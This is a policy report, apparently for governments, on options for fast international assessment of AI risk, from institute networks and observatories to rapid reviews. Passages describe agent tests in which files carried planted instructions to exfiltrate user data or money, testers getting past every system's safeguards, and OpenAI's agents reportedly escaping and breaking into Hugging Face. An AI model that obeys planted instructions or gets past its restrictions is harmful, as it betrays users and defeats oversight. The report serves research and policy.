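The panel issued its second brief in late November, two months after the first and just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The brief covers how countries can build the capacity to use AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the central finding that countries do not need to develop the most advanced models and can instead use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. Data currently receives the least investment, although it is the most reusable of the things countries pay for.

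This brief is for governments that found little of use in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which focuses on the most advanced systems. The evidence in this brief is older than that in the first. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites the brief's figures for April to June, when 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. These figures were almost five months old at publication, but their age matters less here because the gap in use between rich and poor countries changes more slowly than the abilities of the best models.

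One of the brief's conclusions looks too optimistic. According to Xinhua, the panel suggests that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrower systems or adapting open models, with guardrails for the most advanced ones. But the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, explains that the same brief also found safety protections easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. Many of these countries would use an adapted model in those languages. The panel had also warned in July that developers cannot withdraw an open model once it is public. A country that follows this route may depend less on foreign companies, but it takes over some of their safety work and needs people who can do it.

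In July the panel published a list of planned subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Neither of its first two briefs covered a subject on that list. The panel had said the list was not exhaustive, and it could hardly have ignored an incident like the one at OpenAI. But its members have limited time, and each brief on an unexpected event is likely to delay a planned one. There is still no date for the child safety brief, which a ministry drafting rules on children's use of chatbots would need.

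## Smaller options: institute networks, observatories and researcher-led bodies

The UN panel's first brief relied on METR's study of how OpenAI's agents behaved. Every assessment depends on such research, and smaller bodies do much of it. Some test AI systems, some collect data and some ask experts for their opinions. They could also inform governments directly, since a few institutes or researchers can start work without a General Assembly vote.

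### The network of AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes of nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and of the European Union formed a network in November 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the new name reflects a longer-term emphasis on comparable ways of measuring AI rather than on institutional safety frameworks. Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had recommended in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members prioritise working towards agreement on what a safety framework is, as many companies had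 promised to publish one.

The institutes do the work with their own staff, and their main joint product so far is a series of tests. The first, in November 2024, tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the members used two software platforms in order to compare the platforms. The second test covered two models and ten languages. Its lessons, according to a summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, were that scoring is partly subjective, translations are imperfect and automatic scoring has limits. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, less than three months after the first test.

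The third exercise, on AI agents, ran from April to July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International Joint Testing Exercise* as the largest the members have run. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing planted instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger. People marked each run as a pass or a fail, and two other models marked the same runs so that the institutes could see whether AI can take over the scoring.

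The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the rate had reached about 99% in some categories. The AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient, so people still have to read the runs. Two models, nine languages and 156 tasks make about 2,800 runs, which limits how fast the institutes can work.

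A low failure rate could also be misleading. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team looked at the runs and concluded that the models were less competent in Farsi, not more careful, since they often failed to operate the tools the attack required. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

The British institute led the other part, on hacking, in which two models made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. On about half of the 79 easier tasks, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The fraud and leak results come from a single run per task, so small differences between languages in those results may be luck. Faults in the test machines turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts on the easier tasks and in 40% of the other's, so the results may understate what both models can do. The paper is also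 inconsistent about a setting that makes answers more random. In the detailed results, the setting hurts Model E and barely affects Model F, but the list of key findings reverses the two models.

The exercise was meant to improve the methods, so none of this makes it a failure. But the institutes did not name the models, so a minister could not use the results to decide anything about a particular product. The benefit comes later, if institutes and companies start to test in the same way and an assessment panel can compare their figures.

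That has been slow. The network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep usable logs. The members plan to cover agents next. Also in July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It seems that common methods can fall as far behind the technology as a yearly report does.

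The network's membership also limits what it can say. China, which has some of the leading developers, is not a member. The United States is a member but did not take part in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used code from its institute. NIST (2026) wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. If the network began to publish joint findings on named models, its members would have to judge companies that their own governments want to succeed.

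### One country's trend report

A single institute can avoid these negotiations. The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of its own tests of more than 30 models. Because the institute used similar tests throughout, it could show changes over time that no company's report on one model would show. The best models completed about half of the entry-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

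The most useful finding was about safeguards. The institute's testers got past the protections of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A reader of company documents would learn that both models had safeguards, but probably not how much stronger the second model's were.

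The report has some weaknesses because a single government produced it. It does not name the models, so readers cannot tell which companies had improved. The institute belongs to a government department that also promotes the AI industry, and it can test models before release only if companies let it. Other governments had no say in the topics. But a country without a testing institute can read the report for free, and the *International AI Safety Report* can cite it like any other published source.

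### A consortium to assign the tests

AI companies often choose who examines them, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body should choose instead. Developers and independent evaluators would both belong to this body, which would set testing standards, certify evaluators and advise regulators.

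A developer would apply to the consortium before training a new system. The consortium would classify the system as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the computing power used to train it. It would then divide the tests of a frontier system among certified evaluators according to their strengths. The evaluators would continue testing during training, and each would recommend approval or rejection. If an evaluator discovered a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn the other developers and coordinate a response, possibly a joint pause. When a more powerful generation arrived, the older systems would move to the fringe category. Evaluators would still test those systems thoroughly, but with proven methods and without constantly searching for unknown abilities.

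The main argument for having the consortium assign evaluations at fixed prices is that it removes an incentive to be lenient. When developers can pick their evaluators, strict ones lose customers to lenient ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also considered keeping evaluators anonymous, but conceded that this might be unrealistic in a field where most people know each other. Fixed prices could require an exemption from American antitrust law.

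It is less clear that evaluators could justify a verdict. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help in making a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Even so, Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A company's lawyers could attack such a decision by pointing to the faulty test machines and disagreeing judges in the joint exercise.

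Funding and membership are also undecided. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention fees from developers, government subsidies or both. They also describe CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Larger contributors have sometimes tried to use their money as leverage, mostly without success. AI developers might be allowed to join without a vote on standards.

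The hardest problem is countries that stay out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the consortium with a company that certifies organic food. If one country lets in falsely labelled vegetables, shoppers elsewhere are no worse off, but a dangerous AI system developed outside the consortium could harm its members. The idea now has more political backing than in 2023. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

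A working consortium would produce early, detailed results about individual systems. It would not replace an assessment panel, because someone would still have to work out what those results mean for jobs, elections or the spread of weapons.

### A global observatory

An observatory would collect facts about AI in the world rather than test models. Geoff Mulgan, a professor of public policy in London, and Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the research group Collective Intelligence Project, argued for one in Noema. They model it on the IPCC but want it to work "far faster and in more iterative ways".

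They give it six tasks:

- a standard database of AI incidents
- a registry of the AI systems that affect the most people
- shared data on spending, uses and locations
- working groups on fields such as health and education
- policy options and model laws for governments
- a yearly report with predictions and scenarios

Mulgan and Siddarth do not explain in detail how the observatory would be faster, but the list suggests that if staff update the database and registry all year, the writers of the yearly report can start from current, comparable figures. An observatory could also begin to fill the gaps the UN panel found in figures on energy use and the effects of AI laws, and every other assessment could use its data too.

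Parts of the observatory exist already, such as the OECD's incident monitor and policy observatory and Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The registry would be harder to set up, because no company has to tell an international body which systems it runs. Mulgan and Siddarth want rules that give outsiders access to models for scrutiny, and rewards for whistleblowers, but governments would have to pass laws for both. Without those laws, the observatory would get most of its information from companies with little to hide.

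Mulgan and Siddarth say that the observatory's legitimacy will come largely from focusing on facts and analysis and leaving governments to decide what to do. Yet they also propose that it draft model laws. A government that disliked a draft would have a reason to distrust the observatory's incident figures, so the observatory would be wise to leave the drafting to someone else.

### Letting countries report on themselves

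UN bodies monitor risks in several ways that need no large scientific panel. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University sorts them into four approaches in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. (The Global Observatory is a publication on international affairs and has no connection with Mulgan and Siddarth's proposal.)

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Example | Main drawback |
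|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC | Can miss local conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Food insecurity classification | Needs many staff and much coordination |
| Each country | Each country, then the UN | Epidemic risk, aviation and nuclear safety | Uneven, late or incomplete reports |
| UN | Each country | World Bank data portals | Little use to countries without analysts |

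The third approach, national self-reporting, costs the UN least. A UN body writes a common questionnaire, national authorities fill it in, and the UN combines the answers and asks about anything unclear. National officials know their own laws, languages and industries, and a government may take a risk more seriously if its own staff have described it. Every member state could take part, including the many with no seat on either of the large AI assessments.

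For AI, self-reporting would work better for some subjects than for others. A health ministry can report how many hospitals use AI for diagnosis and what has gone wrong, and it is likely to know this better than anyone abroad. But most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, as the UN panel noted. The few that have it are mostly home to the companies that develop those models, and a government might hesitate to report that its most valuable company is a danger to other countries.

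A combined report would also be delayed by the slowest country it waits for. The UN could set a fixed deadline and print a blank for every country that missed it. The report would then come out on time, and a visible blank might embarrass a government into answering the next year. Fournier-Tombs also stresses that the questions must stay comparable from year to year, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a policy has reduced a risk. Keeping them comparable is difficult when one database already lists 1,600 risks.

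Fournier-Tombs expected the UN panel to begin with a global assessment, which it did, and to add national ones over time. The OECD's observatory, or a similar one at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, could share the work by tracking risks country by country and passing the results to the panel.

### Consensus at a research conference

AI researchers could also produce an assessment without government involvement. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise the search for scientific consensus on questions that matter for policy. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. In Bommasani's view, the *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence well but is too large a project to also settle disputes, and the AI summits are too political.

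Bommasani suggests three cheap trials. A standing working group would meet during the year and present its conclusions at the December conference. A special track would invite papers that compare conflicting studies or survey what researchers believe. The main programme would include debates on open disputes, with surveys before and after.

The questions would be narrow. For example, the EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what those methods are. They also have not agreed on whether the computing power used to train a model indicates danger well enough to decide which models a law should cover. Officials need answers, and a few dozen specialists could probably produce useful ones within a year. The network of institutes took 20 months to produce its first guidance on testing.

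Bommasani expects two objections. Many researchers feel that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy. Others think the field is too divided to reach a consensus. Bommasani answers that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. A conference on AI safety in Singapore is a partial precedent. According to Singapore AISI, it brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, who reached a consensus statement.

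Company influence is a more serious problem. AI companies help to fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend it. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can deal with this. Such rules may work for a single paper, where a reviewer can step aside, but if the question is which tests regulators should require, many attendees work for companies with a stake in the answer. The organisers could publish company employees' results separately from everyone else's, so readers can see whether the two groups disagree.

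The researchers who attend also may not be representative, because visas and travel costs keep some away, although online participation would help. No government would have promised to consider the statement, so its influence on officials would depend entirely on its quality.

### Asking the same experts repeatedly

Surveys are the fastest way to find out what experts think, and they do not require the experts to agree. They can also correct researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think. The 2022 survey of language researchers that Bommasani cites asked people for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. Respondents guessed that nearly half of the field believed larger models would solve practically any important problem, but only about a sixth did.

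However, answers can depend heavily on the wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same question had given 2060 a year earlier. When the researchers were asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so a difference of almost 70 years means neither date deserves much trust. The 13-year shift between surveys is more informative because the question stayed the same.

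A panel that keeps the same members can track such shifts more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also contributed forecasts to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. It planned to question about 340 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, AI company employees and other experts every month for three years. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

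Judging that panel's accuracy will take time, but an earlier project by the same institute gives reason for caution. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other risks, and in 2025 the institute checked those that had come due. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had on average given a probability of about 25% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

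All four errors were underestimates of progress. A government that planned around the median forecast would have been late each time, and one that listened only to the people with the best general record would have been later still. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on these short-term questions and opinions about long-term danger, so the results cannot show whether the pessimists or the optimists are right about catastrophe.

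Monthly forecasts are still worth having, mainly as a warning. If several hundred experts move their estimates sharply in one month, an assessment panel has a reason to look at what changed. The forecasts' publishers could print the experts' past errors next to each new figure, so that readers know the experts have underestimated AI before and can allow for it.

### Comparing the options

No small option combines technical depth with wide country coverage. The institutes and the consortium could examine models closely, but only for a limited membership. Self-reporting could include every country but would provide little information about the most advanced systems. A government with little money would probably gain most from reading an existing trend report alongside a monthly forecast. For a group of governments, an observatory would be the best investment because all the other assessments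 could use its data. The cost entries in the table roughly rank the options by the staff and computing they need.

| Option | Status | Frequency | Cost | Technical depth | Country coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Exists | Three joint tests in 2024–25, first guidance in 2026 | Medium, shared by members | High on methods, little on named products | Nine countries and the EU | Government bodies, some with national interests at stake |
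| National trend report | Exists (UK) | First edition in December 2025 | High, needs a testing institute | High | One country | Government body that needs companies' cooperation |
| Evaluation consortium | Proposed | With each new frontier system | High | High | Depends on who joins | Developers are members and may pay |
| Global observatory | Proposed, parts exist | Continuous data, yearly report | Medium | Medium | Potentially worldwide | Depends on funders and on companies' data |
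| National self-reporting | Exists in other fields, proposed for AI | Probably yearly | Low for the UN, higher for countries | Uneven | Potentially every UN member | Low, since governments judge themselves |
| Conference consensus | Proposed, with a precedent in Singapore | Yearly | Low | High on narrow questions | Wherever participants come from | No government control, strong company presence |
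| Expert forecasting panel | Exists | Monthly | Low | Low, opinions rather than tests | Depends on the choice of experts | No government control, some company employees |

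## How other fields review evidence quickly, and what accuracy they lose

The small bodies described so far save time mainly by involving fewer governments. Medical researchers have shortened the evidence review itself. They have repeated thousands of finished reviews with steps left out, so they know roughly how often each shortcut changes the answer.

### What a full review involves and what a rapid one leaves out

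A systematic review answers a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, by gathering all the relevant studies. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the steps. The team first writes a protocol that fixes the question and methods, so that nobody can later choose rules that favour a particular answer. It searches several databases and screens every record against the protocol's criteria. It then extracts data from the studies that qualify, judges how well the researchers carried out each one, and combines the results statistically. Two people often screen the records and extract the data independently, then resolve their differences.

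A full systematic review takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, according to Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of eight months between the last search and publication for 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011, four times the lag of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Full reviews also contain mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite studies in which about 15% of the extracted data items had errors, most of them minor.

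A rapid review takes between a few weeks and a few months. Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, list the usual shortcuts. Reviewers search fewer databases, have one person extract the data instead of two, and rarely combine the results statistically. According to *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems*, a team can also save time by asking narrower questions, adding staff or using existing reviews as its main source, none of which requires weaker methods. The IPCC's 1.5 °C report was fast because its question was narrower.

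### What the shortcuts cost

Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, tested 14 shortened versions of the literature search for each of 60 reviews by Cochrane, an international network known for its thorough methods. If a shortened search missed studies, they recalculated the review's result without them, and Cochrane authors judged whether the conclusion would change.

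Searching only one database, Embase, changed 27% of the conclusions, while searching three databases and checking reference lists changed 8%. Most of these changes were a loss of certainty. Reviewers who combined one database with another, or with reference lists, reached the opposite conclusion in only about 2% of cases. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) found that short searches led to identical or very similar estimates of a treatment's effect. The two results are compatible, because missing a few studies may hardly change the average but still gives reviewers less reason to trust it.

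Marshall and colleagues simulated other shortcuts on a much larger scale by recalculating the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews without the studies that each shortcut would have missed.

| Shortcut | Result changed by at least 20%, or no result left |
|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, the main free medical database | 10% of reviews |
| Leave out studies with fewer than 100 people | 40% |
| Use only the largest study | 45% |
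| Use only the last ten years of studies | 48% |
| Use only the last five years of studies | 69% |

The errors did not consistently make treatments look better or worse. Restricting the search to recent studies did the most damage, because a good drug trial from 15 years ago is still evidence about the same drug. In AI, the same restriction would be almost harmless when reviewing figures on what the best models can do, since old figures describe old models. It would do more harm when reviewing explanations of why models behave as they do, because those stay accurate for longer.

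Rapid reviewers usually combine several shortcuts. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested abbreviated searches, with one person screening the results, on two cancer topics and one public health topic. The rapid versions missed between 0% and 67% of the relevant studies. For the cancer topics, the Cochrane authors would still have drawn the same conclusions, sometimes with less certainty. For the public health topic, two of the three rapid versions found too little evidence to support any conclusion. AI risk research is probably more like the public health topic, because researchers publish in many places and use different words for the same thing.

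Wagner and colleagues asked 325 health decision-makers and guideline writers how much error they would accept to get a faster review. Respondents imagined choosing between a full review that would take 18 months and be certain to give the correct answer, and a rapid one that would take three months but could be wrong. The median respondent would accept at most a 10% risk of a wrong answer, or 6.5% when the question was about drugs to prevent heart disease. Individual limits ranged from zero to 50%. Only four respondents lived in Africa or Asia, so an international panel could not assume that its governments would accept the same risk.

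A 10% risk of error may be tolerable for a single question but too high for each finding in a long assessment. If a report has 30 findings and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, three will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With a 2% risk for each finding, that chance rises to about 55%. A fast report therefore needs stricter standards for each finding than a rapid review of a single drug, or it should contain fewer findings.

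People who use rapid reviews seem aware of their limits. In interviews reported in *Fit for purpose*, guideline writers and others saw the quickest products more often as placeholders that could help them decide whether to start a full review than as a basis for final decisions. An AI ministry could use a short update in the same way, to decide whether to ask a company for data or to commission a fuller study before drafting a law.

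### When to update a review

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) tracked how long 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures lasted before new evidence justified an update. Such evidence included a change in statistical significance, a change of at least half in the size of an effect, or a newly discovered harm. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed an update within two years, and 7% already needed one when they were published. Reviews whose original studies disagreed became outdated at about twice the rate of the others.

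The median is shorter, at just under three years, in fields with many new publications, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. An answer to a question about AI may last only months, as the finding on loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* did.

A living review is meant for questions of this kind. Its authors keep the same protocol and repeat the search at fixed intervals, often every month. Julian Elliott and colleagues, who developed the method, recommend it only if the question matters to decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer. After each search, the authors can add any new studies to a list and publish a new version only if a study changes a conclusion or their confidence in one.

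Reviewers can also check a whole collection of reviews and update only the ones that need it. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that did this for 24 reviews, ranking them by how urgently each needed an update. For an AI assessment, a small team could keep a list of the main findings and record every month whether each one still holds. This would take far less work than a new edition, and readers would know which pages they could still use.

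Frequent updating also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test for an effect at the usual 5% level. Testing once gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing ten times as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one to about 19%. A living review therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single review, or a rule that a surprising result must be confirmed by a second check before it changes a conclusion.

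### The WHO's guideline on COVID-19 drugs

The World Health Organization (WHO) kept a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs during the pandemic. One team continuously searched for new trials and combined their results. When a new trial seemed likely to change practice, the WHO convened a panel of clinicians, patients and methods experts, who judged what doctors should do. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, published each version with a note of what had changed.

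On 16 June 2020, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among the sickest Covid-19 patients. The WHO recommended steroids for such patients 11 weeks later, on 2 September. Its next decision took only five weeks. Results from the WHO's own trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir came out on 15 October, and on 20 November a WHO panel advised against giving the drug to hospital patients.

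The panel had made its advice on remdesivir "conditional", its term for recommendations based on less certain evidence. Doctors could tell from the label that the advice might change. In 2022, after more trial data came in, the panel conditionally recommended the drug for some of the patients it had earlier excluded. An AI panel could label its findings in the same way, so that a later change would not shock readers.

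The panel's reversal on an antibody treatment is the most useful precedent for AI. In September 2021 the panel recommended the treatment for certain patients. A year later, without waiting for new trials in patients, it strongly advised against the same treatment because laboratory tests showed that it was unlikely to work against the Omicron variant. The original trials had been sound, but the virus had changed. In AI, a new model can make a study of last year's safeguards irrelevant in the same way, and a quick test of that model may be enough to justify withdrawing the old finding.

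The WHO could work this fast because large randomised trials measured the same outcome, death within about 28 days. It also had an established method for grading evidence before the pandemic, and experienced teams that could start immediately. An AI panel can prepare the method and teams in advance, but most AI risks have no comparable trials.

### Climate indicators, heatwaves and the ozone layer

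Every year since 2023, an international group of climate scientists has recalculated the main climate indicators from the IPCC's sixth assessment without convening the panel. The fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, appeared in Earth System Science Data on 11 June 2026, less than six months after the end of the year it covers. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025 and its current rate at 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

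No government approves the text, which appears in a scientific journal. The group saves time mainly by updating a limited set of quantities with known methods, and it leaves the broad assessment of impacts and policies to the IPCC. According to EU Reporter, the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service has contracted the work from 2026. That should make the series less dependent on researchers' spare time.

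World Weather Attribution, a research group founded in 2014, works even faster. It estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave, flood or drought, often within days or weeks. The group published its method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2020, so reviewers had checked the procedure before the events it now studies took place. The researchers select events by the harm they cause, define the area and dates, and use weather records to estimate how rare the event is. They then check which climate models simulate such weather realistically and use those to compare today's climate with a cooler one.

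The main result is a probability ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of such an event in a given year today and *p*₀ is the chance without human-caused warming. The group published its analysis of the late June 2021 heatwave eight days after the Canadian village of Lytton reached a record 49.6 °C. The group estimated *p*₁ at about 1 in 1,000 and the ratio at 150 or more, so *p*₀ was at most about 1 in 150,000. The researchers warned that their estimate of *p*₁ was very uncertain because the temperatures were so far outside the previous record. A journal published the peer-reviewed version in December 2022 with the same main conclusions. In this case, reviewing the method first lost little accuracy and gave the public an answer 17 months earlier.

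The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to answer practical questions. Governments write a question into a decision at their yearly meeting and usually name the meeting at which they want the answer. The panel's experts, many of them from industry, already know the chemicals and the products that use them. They set up a task force if necessary, then write a report. The governments discuss the report but don't edit it.

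In May 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. In November the treaty's members asked the panel for possible sources. The panel gave them a preliminary report for a meeting in July 2019 and a final one before their next yearly meeting that November. It concluded that someone had probably resumed production of the gas to make insulating foam. The work took about as long as a yearly AI report, but governments had a usable answer within eight months and knew when to expect it.

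### What carries over to AI

A pre-reviewed method would suit the UN panel's briefs on incidents. Critics of the first brief objected to the choice of incident and to the limited attention to OpenAI's decisions. The panel could agree in advance on what every brief must cover, including the conduct of the company involved, and on how to describe evidence that comes only from that company. Outside experts could review that plan between incidents. The members would then have less to argue about in the weeks after an incident.

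Questions with fixed deadlines would also work if they are narrow. A government could expect a useful answer within six months on which tests of biological misuse are still informative, but not agreement on whether AI will escape human control. The ozone panel's members may disagree about the cost of a new refrigerant, but they agree on what a refrigerant is and how to measure its leaks.

Yearly indicators are harder to transfer to AI because researchers keep having to replace their measures. Climate scientists can keep measuring the rise in temperature since 1850 on the same scale, but once an AI model answers every question in a test correctly, the test can't show whether later models are better. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests for AI are no longer informative. Recent progress shows up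 mainly in the difficult tasks.

Statisticians have the same problem with consumer prices, since shops stop selling old products. They compare the old and new baskets over a common period and join the two series. AI evaluators could similarly run the old and new tests on the same models for at least one edition. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. A reader who didn't have both figures could have mistaken this for faster progress.

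Methods that estimate probabilities from past events fail for the worst AI risks, which have no past cases. World Weather Attribution can estimate the chance of a record heatwave because it has decades of data on ordinary summers. For an AI catastrophe, the only record is the number of years without one. If *n* years have passed and the yearly risk *p* has stayed constant, the highest risk compatible with that record at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For three years, *p* is about 63%. For 30 years, it is still almost 10%. A few years of capable AI agents without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only very high yearly risks, and the systems change too much for the years to be comparable.

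An AI panel would do better to count the less serious events that might precede a catastrophe, such as agents getting past their restrictions. These events are becoming frequent enough to study. But the link between them and a catastrophe would still rest on theory, so the panel could report the count with confidence but would need to attach a clear warning to any danger it inferred from that count.

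### Letting AI do part of the review

AI tools could remove the need for some shortcuts by screening far more papers than people can. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2026) tested a system called otto-SR. The system found 96.7% of the eligible studies in five reviews, while human researchers found 81.7%. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. It then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao estimates would take one person about 12 years. Three of the 12 main results changed in statistical significance. According to a longer abstract of the study, people had checked the discrepancies and verified the data behind those results.

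These reviews were medical, and AI assessors need different information. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 models with published weights on a more relevant set of papers, about computational methods for automating reviews. By combining several models' votes, they found every relevant paper in the test sample while cutting human screening by about 90%.

The models' success rate seems slightly lower across the full collection. Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected and found two that belonged in the review. If that 0.4% rate holds for the rest, the models missed about 147 relevant records, while the review included 1,819 at this stage. They would then have missed roughly 7% of the relevant records, although two errors are too few for a precise estimate. Human screeners miss a larger share in many studies.

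The models did much worse at extracting what the papers had found. They were 97% accurate on the year of publication, but even the strongest recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that the researchers had recorded. The test left out leading commercial models, which might do better. Assessors need to know a study's limitations to judge how far to trust it, so a report based on such extractions would probably sound too certain.

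Systems that carry out the whole review have the same weakness. *MetaRigor* (2026) compares four of them on seven medical reviews with 2,133 facts to report. The best system reported 72% of the facts, and 83% of what it reported was correct. A weaker one reported that 58 patients in one trial had died or were severely disabled, when the correct number was 36. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that found 71% of the studies in a human review. The system's estimate of the average effect differed from the human review's by only 0.12 standard deviations, so a reader who compared just the averages would not have noticed the missing studies.

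Accuracy also depends on the type of data. The health economics case study *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* found that an AI tool extracted 73% of the items correctly on average, but got a quarter of the cost figures wrong. Cochrane therefore published guidance in March 2026 that sorts AI uses by how much human checking they need. For example, reviewers may use an AI agent to explore the literature, but they must check the text when a model drafts a protocol. Cochrane is also testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, within real reviews. The protocol for these tests, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), covers screening, data extraction and judgements of bias. Cochrane expected the results in late 2026.

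Assessing AI poses an extra problem, because the tool's developer may be one of the companies being assessed. A panel could reduce the risk of bias by running models from two competing companies on the same papers and having people check where they differ. It could also use models with published weights for the final record. Zabaleta and Lin point out that researchers can archive these models and repeat the analysis, whereas a company may change a hosted model without telling its users.

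Judging how much a body of evidence proves is harder to automate than finding it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related but different skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that both the people and the models had too little time to form a considered opinion.

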